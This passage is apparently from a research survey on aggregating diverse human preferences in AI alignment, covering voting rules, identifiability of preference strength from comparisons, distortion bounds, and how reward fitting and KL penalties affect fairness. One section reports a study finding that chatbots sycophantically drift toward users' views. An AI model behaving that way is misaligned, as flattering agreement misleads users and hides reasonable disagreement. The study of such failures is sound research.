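A series of votes can be unfair overall even if each vote is fair. Chandak and colleagues point out that a fixed group with 51% of the voters can win every decision. Pooling the data doesn't seem to solve this. In their Moral Machine experiment, they compared a single model trained on equal amounts of data from each of 197 countries with a simple vote among separate country models. The two made the same choice in 84% of decisions chosen to provoke disagreement. With separate models, the developer can at least use a fairer rule to combine the votes.

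One such rule is Sequential Phragmén, which adapts a method that Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed for Swedish elections in the 1890s. Each decision creates a burden of 1, which the rule divides among the people who approve of the result. The rule picks the option that keeps the largest individual burden as small as possible, so people who have already won many decisions have to wait to win again.

Suppose 60 people always want X and 40 always want Y. In the first round, choosing X would put a burden of 1/60 on each of X's supporters, while choosing Y would put 1/40 on each of Y's, so X wins. Choosing X again would raise its supporters' burden to 2/60 each, which is more than 1/40, so Y wins the second round. After five rounds, X has won three times and Y twice.

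More generally, if a group with a share α of the voters agrees on an option in a share β of the rounds, then in about αβ of all rounds at least one of its members approves of the result. It needn't be the same member each time, so some members may do much worse than the group. A stronger guarantee would ensure that at least one particular member approves of the result often enough, but Chandak and colleagues found no rule that provides this without knowing the number of rounds in advance.

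Taking turns is simpler still, and resembles a random draw but in a fixed order. Borodin and Lueger (2026) prove in *Online Temporal Voting* that it also meets the proportional guarantee, apart from a constant shortfall that matters less as the number of rounds grows. It resists strategic voting too. But whoever has the turn can ignore an option that nearly everyone would accept. In Chandak and colleagues' simulations, taking turns produced the lowest average satisfaction of all the rules tested.

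These rules fit shared decisions better than private answers. If a self-driving car company owes a minority some decisions, every member of that minority can benefit from the resulting policy. But plain-language answers owed to community 2 don't help its members if a chatbot sends them to people in community 1. The rules also count every decision equally, so a minority could win on restaurant recommendations and lose on medical advice. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting decisions by importance, but someone would have to set the weights.

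### Cost and contradictory answers

Bachmann and colleagues object that complex collective procedures are infeasible during use. The objection applies to some of these methods much more than to others. A vote by 200 simulated people on 50 candidates needs 10,000 predicted ratings for each question. Modular Pluralism needs six comments before the large model starts its answer. A random draw needs only one model to write one answer, although the developer has to train and store all the models. The developer could save time during use by training a single model to imitate the winners of simulated votes, but would then have to retrain it to change the voting rule.

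Combining answers one question at a time can also lead to contradictions. Suppose three community models all apply the rule that doctors should recommend a treatment only if it is both safe and effective. One model rates a treatment as safe and effective, another as safe but ineffective, and the third as effective but unsafe. If a user asks about each point separately, the combined answers will be that the treatment is safe, that it is effective, and that doctors should not recommend it, each by two votes to one.

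Voting on complete answers avoids this within a single response. Randomly choosing one model for an entire conversation avoids it across several responses, provided that the model is consistent. But two patients with the same condition could receive opposite advice, as could one patient who asks again the next day. Such inconsistency may be acceptable for recipes but is hard to defend for medicine.

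### Disagreement that vanishes within a conversation

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a system can represent a population perfectly without exposing anyone to a different view. Suppose half of a chatbot's users support a policy and half oppose it, and the chatbot agrees with each of them. Its answers are split 50–50, as its users are, but no user hears the other side. The concern is realistic because training on human preferences tends to make models sycophantic, meaning they agree with users even when they shouldn't.

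Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to say when its view is one of several reasonable ones, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only in response to reasons. They tested two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on questions about contested values. Both tended to move towards the user's view and scored poorly on revising their positions for good reasons. The test was small and did not include systems that combine several communities' models.

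Systems that combine outputs at inference could still give in to users who object. A randomly drawn community model might first express a view that the user dislikes, then abandon it as soon as the user objects. Showing several answers at the start makes the disagreement visible, but the model that handles follow-up questions can still drift towards whichever answer the user prefers. To find out whether minority views survive, a developer would have to test both the system's first reply and its replies after a user objects.

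## Can strength of preference be known and compared?

In the three-community example, averaging the reward functions puts C, the plain-language answer, first because community 2 gives it a reward of 8. Whether that 8 should count depends on whether a reward of 8 means the same amount for one person as for another, and on whether a developer could learn the number from people's choices. These questions are separate because a developer could know each person's preferences perfectly and still have no common unit for comparing them, or could accept a common unit and lack the data.

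### A common unit has to be assumed

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' rewards measures how consistently a person chooses between them, not how much they care. A gap of 1 always means that the person picks the response with the higher reward 73% of the time. Someone with a mild but consistent preference for short answers may pick the shorter one 99% of the time, which gives a gap of 4.6. A patient choosing between two explanations of a serious diagnosis may care far more but waver, which gives a gap near 0.

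The problem is exact. Suppose that person i chooses with their own level of noise, t_i:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_i(A) − r_i(B)) / t_i)

Doubling both a person's rewards and t_i, the noise in their choices, leaves every choice probability unchanged. Even unlimited comparisons from one person therefore can't distinguish strong preferences with erratic choices from weak preferences with steady choices. The usual model sets t_i to 1 for everyone. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each person by a vector of preference weights and scales every vector to length 1. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) puts everyone's utilities between 0 and 1. Each convention determines how much influence a person gets, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

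Critics who use only rankings can avoid this choice, but the volume-based rules for policies still require knowing how each person trades off one response against another. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that preferences over gambles, such as policies, can't be inferred from comparisons of single texts without making assumptions. A maximal lottery also avoids this problem, because it uses only win rates.

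### Two populations with the same win rate

Now suppose that everyone accepts the Bradley–Terry unit. The data can still fail to reveal the average reward, as these two populations show:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often people choose A over B | Everyone: 55% | Three quarters: 73%; one quarter: 1% |
| Reward for A minus reward for B | Everyone: 0.20 | Three quarters: 0.99; one quarter: −4.60 |
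| Pooled share choosing A | 55% | 55% |
| Average reward gap | 0.20 | −0.40 |

The average reward favours A in population 1 and B in population 2. If each person gives one anonymous answer, the two datasets look identical however many people answer. Any method that has to pick A or B must therefore pick the same option for both populations, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

This happens because the logistic function is curved. If the chance of choosing A rose in a straight line with the reward gap, the pooled share would reveal the average gap, but Halpern and colleagues note that this works only for a straight line. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that without information about annotators, nobody can learn the ranking by average reward under any continuous model of choice, even with only two responses and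 two types of people.

Shirali and colleagues also give a reason to use the average. Adding 10 to all of one person's rewards doesn't change how well the rewards fit the comparisons or which response has the highest average, but it would make a maximin rule ignore that person. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid this dependence on arbitrary constants. This is a reason not to apply maximin to rewards learned from comparisons, though a weaker one if people can agree on a zero, such as the value of getting no answer.

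### What a second answer from the same person adds

If the developer could ask each person about A and B twice, the answers would distinguish the two populations. The same person would pick A both times with probability 0.55², or 30%, in population 1 and 40% in population 2. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to correct DPO. Their method requires pairs of labels known to come from the same person, but not that person's identity. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, because a model trained on pairs of answers to different questions can predict how likely two answers to the same question are to agree.

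Ordinary DPO assumes that the share of people choosing A is σ(h), where h is the reward gap that the policy implies. The corrected version assumes

share choosing A = σ(h) + (α/2) × σ''(h) × V

where σ'' is the curvature of the logistic function, V is the estimated variance of the reward gap across people, and α sets the strength of the correction. The theory recommends α = 1, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO.

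In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of people, DPO favoured a compromise near the middle type's favourite, although the average reward was higher near the other two types' favourites. The correction moved the policy towards those two favourites, and values of α above 1 moved it further.

But the correction doesn't solve the example above. In population 2, ordinary DPO gives a gap of 0.20, and training from there with α = 1 raises it to about 0.34, further from the true gap of −0.40. The variance shows that people differ, but not whether A's supporters or B's feel more strongly.

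### Learning only from unanimous answers

Shirali and colleagues have another method that does find the right average, if the developer knows the types of people and gets a label from each type for every pair. It depends on a convenient fact about the logistic function, which is that σ(t)/σ(−t) = exp(t). Multiplying this over all the types gives

P(all types choose A) / P(all types choose B) = exp(sum of the types' reward gaps)

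The developer can keep only the pairs on which every type agrees, fit the policy to those, and divide by the number of types to get the average gap.

If we treat population 2 as four types of equal size, all four choose A with probability 0.73³ × 0.01, or 0.4%, and all four choose B with probability 0.27³ × 0.99, or 1.9%. The logarithm of the ratio is −1.61, and dividing by four gives the correct average of −0.40. However, the types agree on only 2.3% of pairs, so the developer would need about 170 labels for each pair the method can use.

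A better loss function can't avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and converges on the right answer must discard every pair on which the types disagree. This theorem covers losses that depend on the responses only through the policy and the reference policy. To use all the data, the developer can train a reward model for each type, average the models, relabel the comparisons with the average and then run DPO. This takes more training and storage, but because it uses all the data, the reward stage is the natural place to combine values for a developer who wants the average.

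Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. The trained policy agreed with the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. For reward models, the figures were 93.9% and 89.6%. The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers redrew the three types' labels for each pair until all three agreed and did not count the discarded labels.

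Shirali and colleagues regard a trained policy as a tool for making decisions. They don't think anyone should use it to represent what the public wants, even when averaging is appropriate and the estimate is sound. On this view, researchers who want to know what people think about abortion should ask people rather than the finished chatbot.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels by making an assumption about the population. They explain that the usual fit goes wrong because of how it weights people. When the differences between responses' features are normally distributed, it weights each person by the variance of their choices, so people with firm preferences count least. For one comparison this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the person's probability of choosing the first response. It is 0.25 for someone who chooses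 at random and about 0.01 for someone who is 99% sure.

The sign estimator chooses rewards that put as many comparisons as possible in the right order, regardless of the size of the pooled percentages. If the reward model can assign any score, this amounts to the Kemeny rule, a voting rule that picks the ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons. In practice, the estimator uses a smooth approximation of the count of correct comparisons, which a computer can optimise.

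This gives the same ranking as average reward if people's preferences are symmetric around the average, so that for everyone who likes a response more than average, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. The response with the higher average reward then also wins the majority of comparisons.

The assumption rules out the cases where strength of preference matters most. In population 2, many people slightly prefer A and a few strongly prefer B, so the sign estimator picks A, as the ordinary fit does. It also gives the wrong answer on Aouad and colleagues' own example, in which a response slightly helps 70% of people and badly harms the rest. In the three-community example, it ranks B first and C last, although C has the highest average reward.

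Real populations may be close enough to symmetric for the method to help. Aouad and colleagues tested it on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one chatbot answer to another. The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, but the method still reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preference weights from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly from about 12% to 8%. It also did better than sorting people into two, three or five clusters, even though clustering used information about who gave each answer. But the simulated people disagreed only mildly, and their choice probabilities differed by about 10 percentage points on average.

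The guarantee also needs a lot of data. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as many comparisons. Still, if symmetry holds, a developer can combine preferences in the data and get the ranking that averaging rewards would give.

### Asking better questions

Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. This seems to contradict the impossibility result, but they assume that everyone's vector of preference weights has the same magnitude, so a person can feel strongly about one trade-off only by caring less about others. They also assume that the developer can ask about any trade-off between the features of responses.

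One comparison per person still can't show how unequally people benefit. Suppose that in one town half the people like warm answers, half like cold ones, and nobody cares about length. In another, half like short answers, half like long ones, and nobody cares about warmth. Both towns split 50–50 between a warm, short answer and a cold, long one, and also between a warm, long answer and a cold, short one. But if each person makes both comparisons, everyone in the first town picks either the warm answer both times or the cold one both times, while everyone in the second picks either the short answer both times or the long one both times. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences, so the developer can apply any welfare function. One comparison is enough if people answer only when their preference is strong.

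Another option is to ask people for the best of three responses. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that utilities across the population follow a joint normal distribution. Pairwise choices don't determine how the utilities are correlated. For example, every pair might split 50–50 because three responses appeal to people independently, or because two of them are near-copies. When people choose from all three, each response gets a third of the votes in the first case, but the near-copies get about a quarter each in the second. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify the averages and the correlations, up to an overall shift and scale. However, each person's choice depends only on their own ranking, so comparing one person's utilities with another's relies on the assumed normal distribution.

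Ratings can supply the missing scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add two yes-or-no labels to each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. For example, if these thresholds are at 0 and 1 on the reward scale and rewards follow a normal distribution, a response that 84% of people call acceptable and 50% call good has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. This works only if "good" means the same to everyone, which brings back the problem of a common unit. Fang and colleagues took their labels from other reward models and AI judges, so their experiments don't test whether people share the thresholds.

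Developers could also record how long people take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that response times can reveal the population's average preference even when the labels are anonymous. Its model assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so a naturally hasty person would appear to care more than they do. The standard datasets don't yet include response times.

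### How much welfare can comparisons lose?

A developer who has only anonymous comparisons can still ask how bad the result could be. Distortion measures this as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half the average welfare that was possible.

Gölz and colleagues calculate distortion for people with utilities between 0 and 1 who choose x over y with probability σ(k × (u(x) − u(y))). The number k measures how consistently people choose. (The paper calls it β, but here β is the weight of the KL penalty.) If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

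D = (k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

For example, suppose k = 5 and there are 100 responses. One has a utility of 1 for a 20% minority and 0 for everyone else. The other 99 each have a utility of 0 for the minority and 0.1 for everyone else. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, because the minority's strong preference cancels the majority's weak one. The first response has an average utility of 0.20, 2.5 times the others' 0.08, but nothing in the data identifies it, so a method that guesses will nearly always choose one of the others.

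Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. The proof encloses the logistic curve between straight lines, which gives

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ k × (L × average utility of x − ℓ × average utility of y)

where L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(k) − ½)/k. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any rival, including the policy with the highest welfare. The left-hand side is therefore at least 0 when x comes from the Nash policy and y from the best one, so the best policy's welfare is at most L/ℓ times the Nash policy's. This ratio equals D.

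Without a KL penalty, standard reward learning picks the Borda winner. The proof for that case uses the inequality twice, which gives an upper bound of D².

| k | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning, and the least any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
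| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large k, the true worst case for reward learning lies somewhere between about k and k²/4.

The three-community example fits this model if the developer divides every reward by 8 and sets k to 8. The bound for Nash learning is then 4.0. Nash learning without a penalty always answers B, which has an average reward of 1.25, compared with 2.80 for C. It therefore loses a factor of 2.24, which is well within the bound but still a large loss for anyone who trusts these reward values.

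Collecting more answers per person doesn't remove the bound for most voting rules. The bound still applies to any rule that is no more likely than a uniformly random pick to choose a response that loses every majority vote. To do better, a method would have to link each person's answers and sometimes choose a response that most people vote against.

These results strengthen the case for choosing a policy directly from anonymous comparisons. However, we can't use distortion to settle whether people's utilities are comparable, because it is a ratio of summed utilities and so assumes that they are. Someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to care about the ratio.

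### When the data and the reference policy differ

The bound for Nash learning holds for any reference policy, any limit on how far the trained policy may move from it, and any mix of comparisons, provided that the developer compares the trained policy only with policies subject to the same limit. Standard reward learning has no such guarantee, and its distortion can grow exponentially with k.

Suppose k is 10. Nearly everyone assigns utilities of 0.1, 0 and 1 to three responses X, Y and Z, but two people in 10,000 assign them 0, 1 and 0. Suppose also that Z appears tens of thousands of times as often as X or Y, so almost all the comparisons involve Z. X and Y both lose to Z nearly every time, but Y wins slightly more often because the minority prefers it. The reward model therefore scores Y above X.

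This is harmless if the system can write Z. But suppose the reference policy almost never writes Z and writes X and Y equally often. The KL limit then leaves only X and Y to choose from, and reward learning picks Y, whose average utility is 500 times lower than X's. Nash learning would pick X, which beats Y in 73% of comparisons.

The example is extreme, but milder mismatches can also change the result. Shirali and colleagues estimated political groups' rewards for the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew surveys. On 306 of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda ranking, and on 136 it also changed the winner. For half of the 306, moving 23% of the probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. None of these changes would affect the average reward.

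A developer can reduce the risk by collecting comparisons between responses that the reference policy generates. Gölz and colleagues did not establish how large the distortion of reward learning can be in that case. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, so reward learning may do better than the worst cases suggest.

### Which assumptions a developer could test

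Before averaging rewards, a developer should check that the disagreement is real. A 50–50 split might mean that people hold lasting, opposite views, or that most of them see no difference but had to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when comparison data can separate these explanations. Letting people answer "about the same" would help, and so would asking some of them similar questions a week later.

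The developer could also test symmetry by collecting several linked answers from each person in a small sample, estimating each person's rewards, and checking whether the minority on each question feels more strongly than the majority. If so, the developer has a reason to train separate reward models, at least for those questions; otherwise, pooled comparisons may be good enough.

No set of comparisons can show whether two people who choose with equal consistency also care equally. The developer could look for other evidence, such as how long people would wait for the answer they prefer. But a busy person gives up more by waiting than an idle one does, so this evidence also needs a common unit.

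## Do guarantees won at one stage survive the later ones?

A developer can choose a voting rule for its properties, apply it correctly, and still get a system that lacks them. This happens for two main reasons. First, a reward model has to score every possible response with a limited set of parameters, so it may be unable to represent the combined preference. Second, policy training can exaggerate the preferences the reward model does represent, so that the policy almost always gives the response that only a narrow majority prefers.

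### How a fitted reward can reverse a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem for pooled comparisons assumes that the reward model can give each response any score, which real reward models can't do. In a simple design, each response has a fixed list of features and the developer learns only their weights, so the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the features.

Requiring a linear reward rules out many rankings. In an example from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, three responses are described by a single feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in that order or in reverse, but not in any of the other four orders.

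Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call the study of voting under this restriction linear social choice. They assume that each voter's rewards are also linear and that each voter ranks all the responses. They prove that even with this much information, the fitted reward can rank a response below one that everybody likes less. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and practically every other convex loss that developers use, including hinge and exponential loss.

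The construction needs two features, say length and accuracy. One group, 60% of the voters, gives both features a weight of 1. The other 40% give length a weight of −1 and don't care about accuracy. There are three responses, a, b and c, and each has a near-copy.

| Response | Length | Accuracy | Reward for the 60% | Reward for the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.542 |
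| Copy of a | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.540 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.283 |
| Copy of b | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.280 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of c | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everybody prefers the copy of c to c, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks c higher.

The reason is easier to see without the copies. The groups then disagree about every pair of a, b and c, always by 60% to 40%, and the best fit spaces the rewards evenly at 0.54, 0.27 and 0. Length alone can produce these rewards, so it gets a weight of 0.27 and accuracy gets a weight of 0. With the copies, each disputed comparison appears four times, and the weights hardly change. The copy of c is slightly more accurate than c but gets a lower reward, because it is slightly shorter and accuracy has almost no weight. Only one of the 15 comparisons is unanimous, and it has little effect on the fit because the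 two responses are very similar.

(The published proof makes the copy's gain in accuracy smaller than its loss of length, in which case the larger group would prefer c. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the gain has to be larger, as it is in this table. The theorem still holds.)

The error is in the weights, which the developer will also use to score new responses, so it matters even though the reward difference is only 0.002 and the voters barely prefer the copy. For example, both groups would gain a full point over c from a new response that is one unit shorter and two units more accurate. That is as much as the larger group gains from a over b, yet the new response's fitted reward is about 0.2 below c's.

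More data doesn't help, because the Bradley–Terry fit converges on the wrong ranking. Rawat simulated this example with noisy voters, who chose the copy of c over c only about 62% of the time. As comparisons per pair rose from 5 to 2,000, the fit reversed the unanimous preference in a growing share of runs, reaching 100%.

### A Copeland-style repair

Majority labels don't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward to majority labels reproduces every majority preference whenever a linear reward can do so. But they also prove that every linear rule based only on which response wins each majority vote sometimes violates unanimity. Their proof uses majorities that form a consistent ranking no linear reward can reproduce. Any such rule must then reverse at least one majority, and because it doesn't take the size of the majorities into account, the one it reverses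 may be unanimous.

By contrast, Xiao and colleagues show that majority labels guarantee unanimity when the reward model can assign any score. Both cases use the same voting rule and differ only in the reward model.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which builds a ranking from the top:

1. Calculate each response's Copeland score.
2. List every pair on which the voters are unanimous.
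3. Take the response with the highest Copeland score and check whether some set of weights ranks it first while respecting all the unanimous preferences. If not, try the response with the next-highest score.
4. Fill second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continue down the ranking.

Each check is a small linear program, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses. The rule satisfies unanimity, and it reproduces the full majority ranking whenever a linear reward can. If more than half the voters rank a response first, the rule does too. Raising the winner in a voter's ranking never makes it lose. A Condorcet winner has the highest Copeland score, so the rule ranks it first whenever suitable weights can put it there.

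In Rawat's simulation, this rule never reversed the unanimous preference, and it recovered the full majority ranking in every run with 100 comparisons per pair. It respected unanimity even with five noisy comparisons per pair, which couldn't have revealed which preference was unanimous, so the simulation apparently supplied that information. A real developer would have to estimate it. Both methods ranked response a first, so the smaller group was equally badly off under each. The repair matters for responses lower in the ranking, or for prompts where the better responses aren't available.

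The rule also assumes that each voter's ranking comes from a linear reward, which guarantees that some set of weights respects all the unanimous preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* drops this assumption. It adjusts each response's linear reward, using a linear program to find the smallest total adjustment that ranks every pair of responses the way all or most voters do. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method ignores enough of them to break the cycle, but never ignores a unanimous preference. The adjusted rewards satisfy unanimity and Condorcet consistency for any set of voters.

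A new response has no adjustment, so the developer can score it using only the linear part. A second version of the program therefore also penalises the linear part for each pair it ranks wrongly. On real data with labels from individual annotators, this linear reward violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a Bradley–Terry fit. This is a useful reduction, but there is no longer any guarantee.

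### Whether richer reward models or better data would help

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that a more flexible reward model isn't enough to guarantee unanimity. Unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on its parameters.

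In the polynomial proof, two thirds of the voters care only about one feature and the rest only about another. They disagree about every pair of responses except one. The proof uses disputed responses for which the best-fitting reward falls as either feature rises. In the undisputed pair, one response is slightly better on both features, so every voter prefers it but the fitted reward ranks it lower. The proof needs more responses as the reward model becomes more flexible, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A larger model therefore makes this failure harder to construct but doesn't remove it, because the number of possible responses is practically unlimited. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers of a fixed size, the kind of network that developers use.

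They also explain why disagreement causes problems for pairs that nobody disputes. When voters disagree about a comparison, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss for some of them, so disagreement limits the overall size of the weights. Within that limit, the fitted weights depend most on comparisons that are more frequent or that involve responses with very different features.

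This suggests changing the data instead of the reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward satisfies unanimity, even for responses outside the training data, if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, the two responses are the same distance apart in every comparison, and at least two voters have different weights. Under these conditions, each voter's loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and how closely their direction matches that of the voter's own weights. If the fitted weights misranked a change that everyone wants, turning them towards that change without altering their size would bring them closer to every voter's weights and reduce everyone's loss, so they couldn't have been the best fit.

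A developer can equalise the distances by rescaling the feature differences. Covering every direction evenly is much harder, because language models use thousands of features and real responses vary far more along some of them than others. Even under these ideal conditions, the result can go against majority preferences, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. With two groups, respecting every majority would mean using only one group's weights when it makes up 51% of the population and only the other's when it makes up 49%.

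Their results may be most relevant to constitutional methods, in which the voters are a few written principles. Hundreds of annotators will rarely be unanimous, but one response can easily be better than another on every principle, for example by being more helpful, more honest and less harmful. A reward model that ranks the better response lower has made a clear mistake.

Richer features can also reveal conflicts that simpler ones hide. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study this in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They divide a reward model's avoidable loss into an *embedding loss*, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and an *agreement cost*, which comes from preferences that no single set of rewards can reproduce.

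In their example, three responses form the same two-to-one cycle as Ann, Bob and Cara's. If the features can't distinguish the first response from the third, both get the same reward and the model predicts a 50% split between them. If the features distinguish all three, the embedding loss disappears, but the best fit still predicts a 50% split for every pair. In both cases, the total avoidable loss is about 0.057 for each pair of different responses.

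Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated preferences and on human judgments of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They conclude that a richer representation can make the reward model worse. But a model with more features can always leave the extra ones unused, so the best achievable total can't rise unless something else restricts the rewards. The intermediate minimum must come partly from such a restriction or from imperfect fitting. The more reliable finding is that a better representation can't remove a majority cycle, so a developer who wants to respect majorities needs a rule for cycles as well as a larger model.

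### How a small reward gap becomes near-certainty

Suppose that the reward model is perfect. Policy training can still change the result, because the KL-penalised policy multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is their difference in reward. This table shows how often the policy gives the majority's response when there are two responses and the reference policy writes them equally often:

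| β | 51% of people prefer it | 90% of people prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9% |

A 51–49 split gives a reward gap of only 0.04. At β = 1 the policy reproduces the split, but at β = 0.01 it treats a nearly even split much like an overwhelming majority. In the three-community example, the policy trained on pooled comparisons writes B 36% of the time at β = 1, 61% at β = 0.1 and over 99.9% at β = 0.01, even though B beats C with only 51% of the vote.

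*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general version of this. For any fixed KL penalty weight β, the optimal policy almost always picks the best option once its reward exceeds the second-best option's by a large enough multiple of β. For example, a response that the reference policy produces 1% of the time is produced 99% of the time by the optimal policy when its reward exceeds every other response's by 9.2β.

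A larger β protects minorities from this effect, but it can also make the policy violate unanimity. Kim and colleagues define unanimity for policies as the requirement that if everyone ranks one response above another, the policy gives the first at least as much probability. Suppose that everyone prefers A to B, the reward for A is 2 higher than the reward for B, and the reference policy produces A 10% of the time and B 90%. With β = 1, the trained policy produces A only 45% of the time, so it violates unanimity even though the reward model satisfies it. With β = 0.5, it produces A 86% of the time. Lowering β makes the policy follow the reward model's ranking more closely but reflect the population's divisions less closely, so no single value is right for every prompt.

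*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different penalty to avoid what it calls *preference collapse*, in which the trained policy almost stops expressing minority preferences. The policy should instead give each response a probability proportional to exp(reward), which reproduces the vote exactly when there are two responses. The KL penalty achieves this only if β is 1 and the reference policy gives every response the same probability. The paper recommends matching the reward model's probabilities only for prompts without a single correct answer, so someone has to decide which prompts qualify. With more than two responses, these probabilities can also differ from the shares of people who rank each response first. In the three-community example, B would appear most often, although the fewest people rank it first.

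### Evidence that training narrows behaviour

Halpern and colleagues cite several studies in which preference training amplified majority views or made a model's responses less varied. Some of the most detailed recent measurements come from tasks with checkable answers. They show how optimisation affects variety, but not whether a community loses its preferred answer.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained toy models that choose each token by looking only at the previous one. Every valid answer earned the same reward, so according to the formula for the optimal policy, training should have preserved the reference policy's mix of valid answers. With β = 0.02, the models gave valid answers 99.6% of the time, but very few different ones. The result was similar for eight starting models. The models were too simple to represent the ideal mix, and training favoured validity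 at the expense of variety.

This experiment combines both causes of lost guarantees. It suggests that a policy could drop one of two responses even if the reward model scores them equally, though a large language model can represent a mixture much more easily than these toy models can.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measured how much variety a stronger KL penalty preserves in a small language model. On the PantryPlan task, the model's diversity score was 0.91 before training and 0.93 after training with a KL penalty of β = 0.3. The trained model solved 83% of problems in at least one of eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the same penalty produced a diversity score of only 0.10, and the model solved 21% of problems. A method that rehearsed correct solutions found during training solved 82% of the mathematical problems, with a diversity score of 0.04.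 A KL penalty can therefore preserve variety that the reference policy already has, but how much it reduces performance depends heavily on the task. If the reference policy rarely expresses a community's view, a stronger penalty will also keep that view rare.

### Which properties each rule has

The next table describes each rule under ideal conditions: a fixed list of responses, complete information about the preferences the rule uses, exact fitting, and no KL penalty. Proportionality here means each community's favourite response appears about as often as the community's share of the population. T marks a published theorem, and I marks an inference from the rule's definition or from a worked example. One counterexample is enough to infer that a rule "fails".

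| Rule | Unanimity | Condorcet consistency | Clone independence | Scale invariance | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels with a Bradley–Terry fit | Holds if the reward model can assign any score (T) | Fails (T) | Fails (T) | Holds if people choose without noise (I) | Fails (I) |
| Majority labels with a Bradley–Terry fit | Holds if the reward model can assign any score (T) | Holds if the reward model can assign any score (T) | Holds if there is a Condorcet winner (I) | Holds if people choose without noise (I) | Fails (T) |
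| Summed rewards | Holds if every weight is positive (I) | Fails (I) | Holds (I) | Fails (I) | Fails (I) |
| Volumetric policy rule: maximum quantile fairness | Holds with the tie-break (I) | Fails (I) | Fails (I) | Holds (I) | Fails (I) |
| Maximal lottery | Holds (T) | Holds (T) | Holds for exact copies only (T) | Holds if people choose without noise (I) | Fails (T) |
| Output vote by ranked pairs | Holds among the generated candidates (I) | Holds among the generated candidates (I) | Holds (I) | Holds (I) | Fails (I) |
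| Random selection of one person's favourite | Holds (I) | Fails (I) | Holds (I) | Holds (I) | Holds over many uses (I) |

The condition about noise is needed because, in the Bradley–Terry model, scaling up a person's rewards makes their choices more consistent. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B by a reward difference of 0.1, and 40% prefer B to A by the same amount. A wins 50.5% of comparisons. If the minority's rewards are multiplied by ten, A wins only 42%, although nobody's ranking has changed. Rules based on win rates are therefore scale-invariant only when people always choose the response they prefer.

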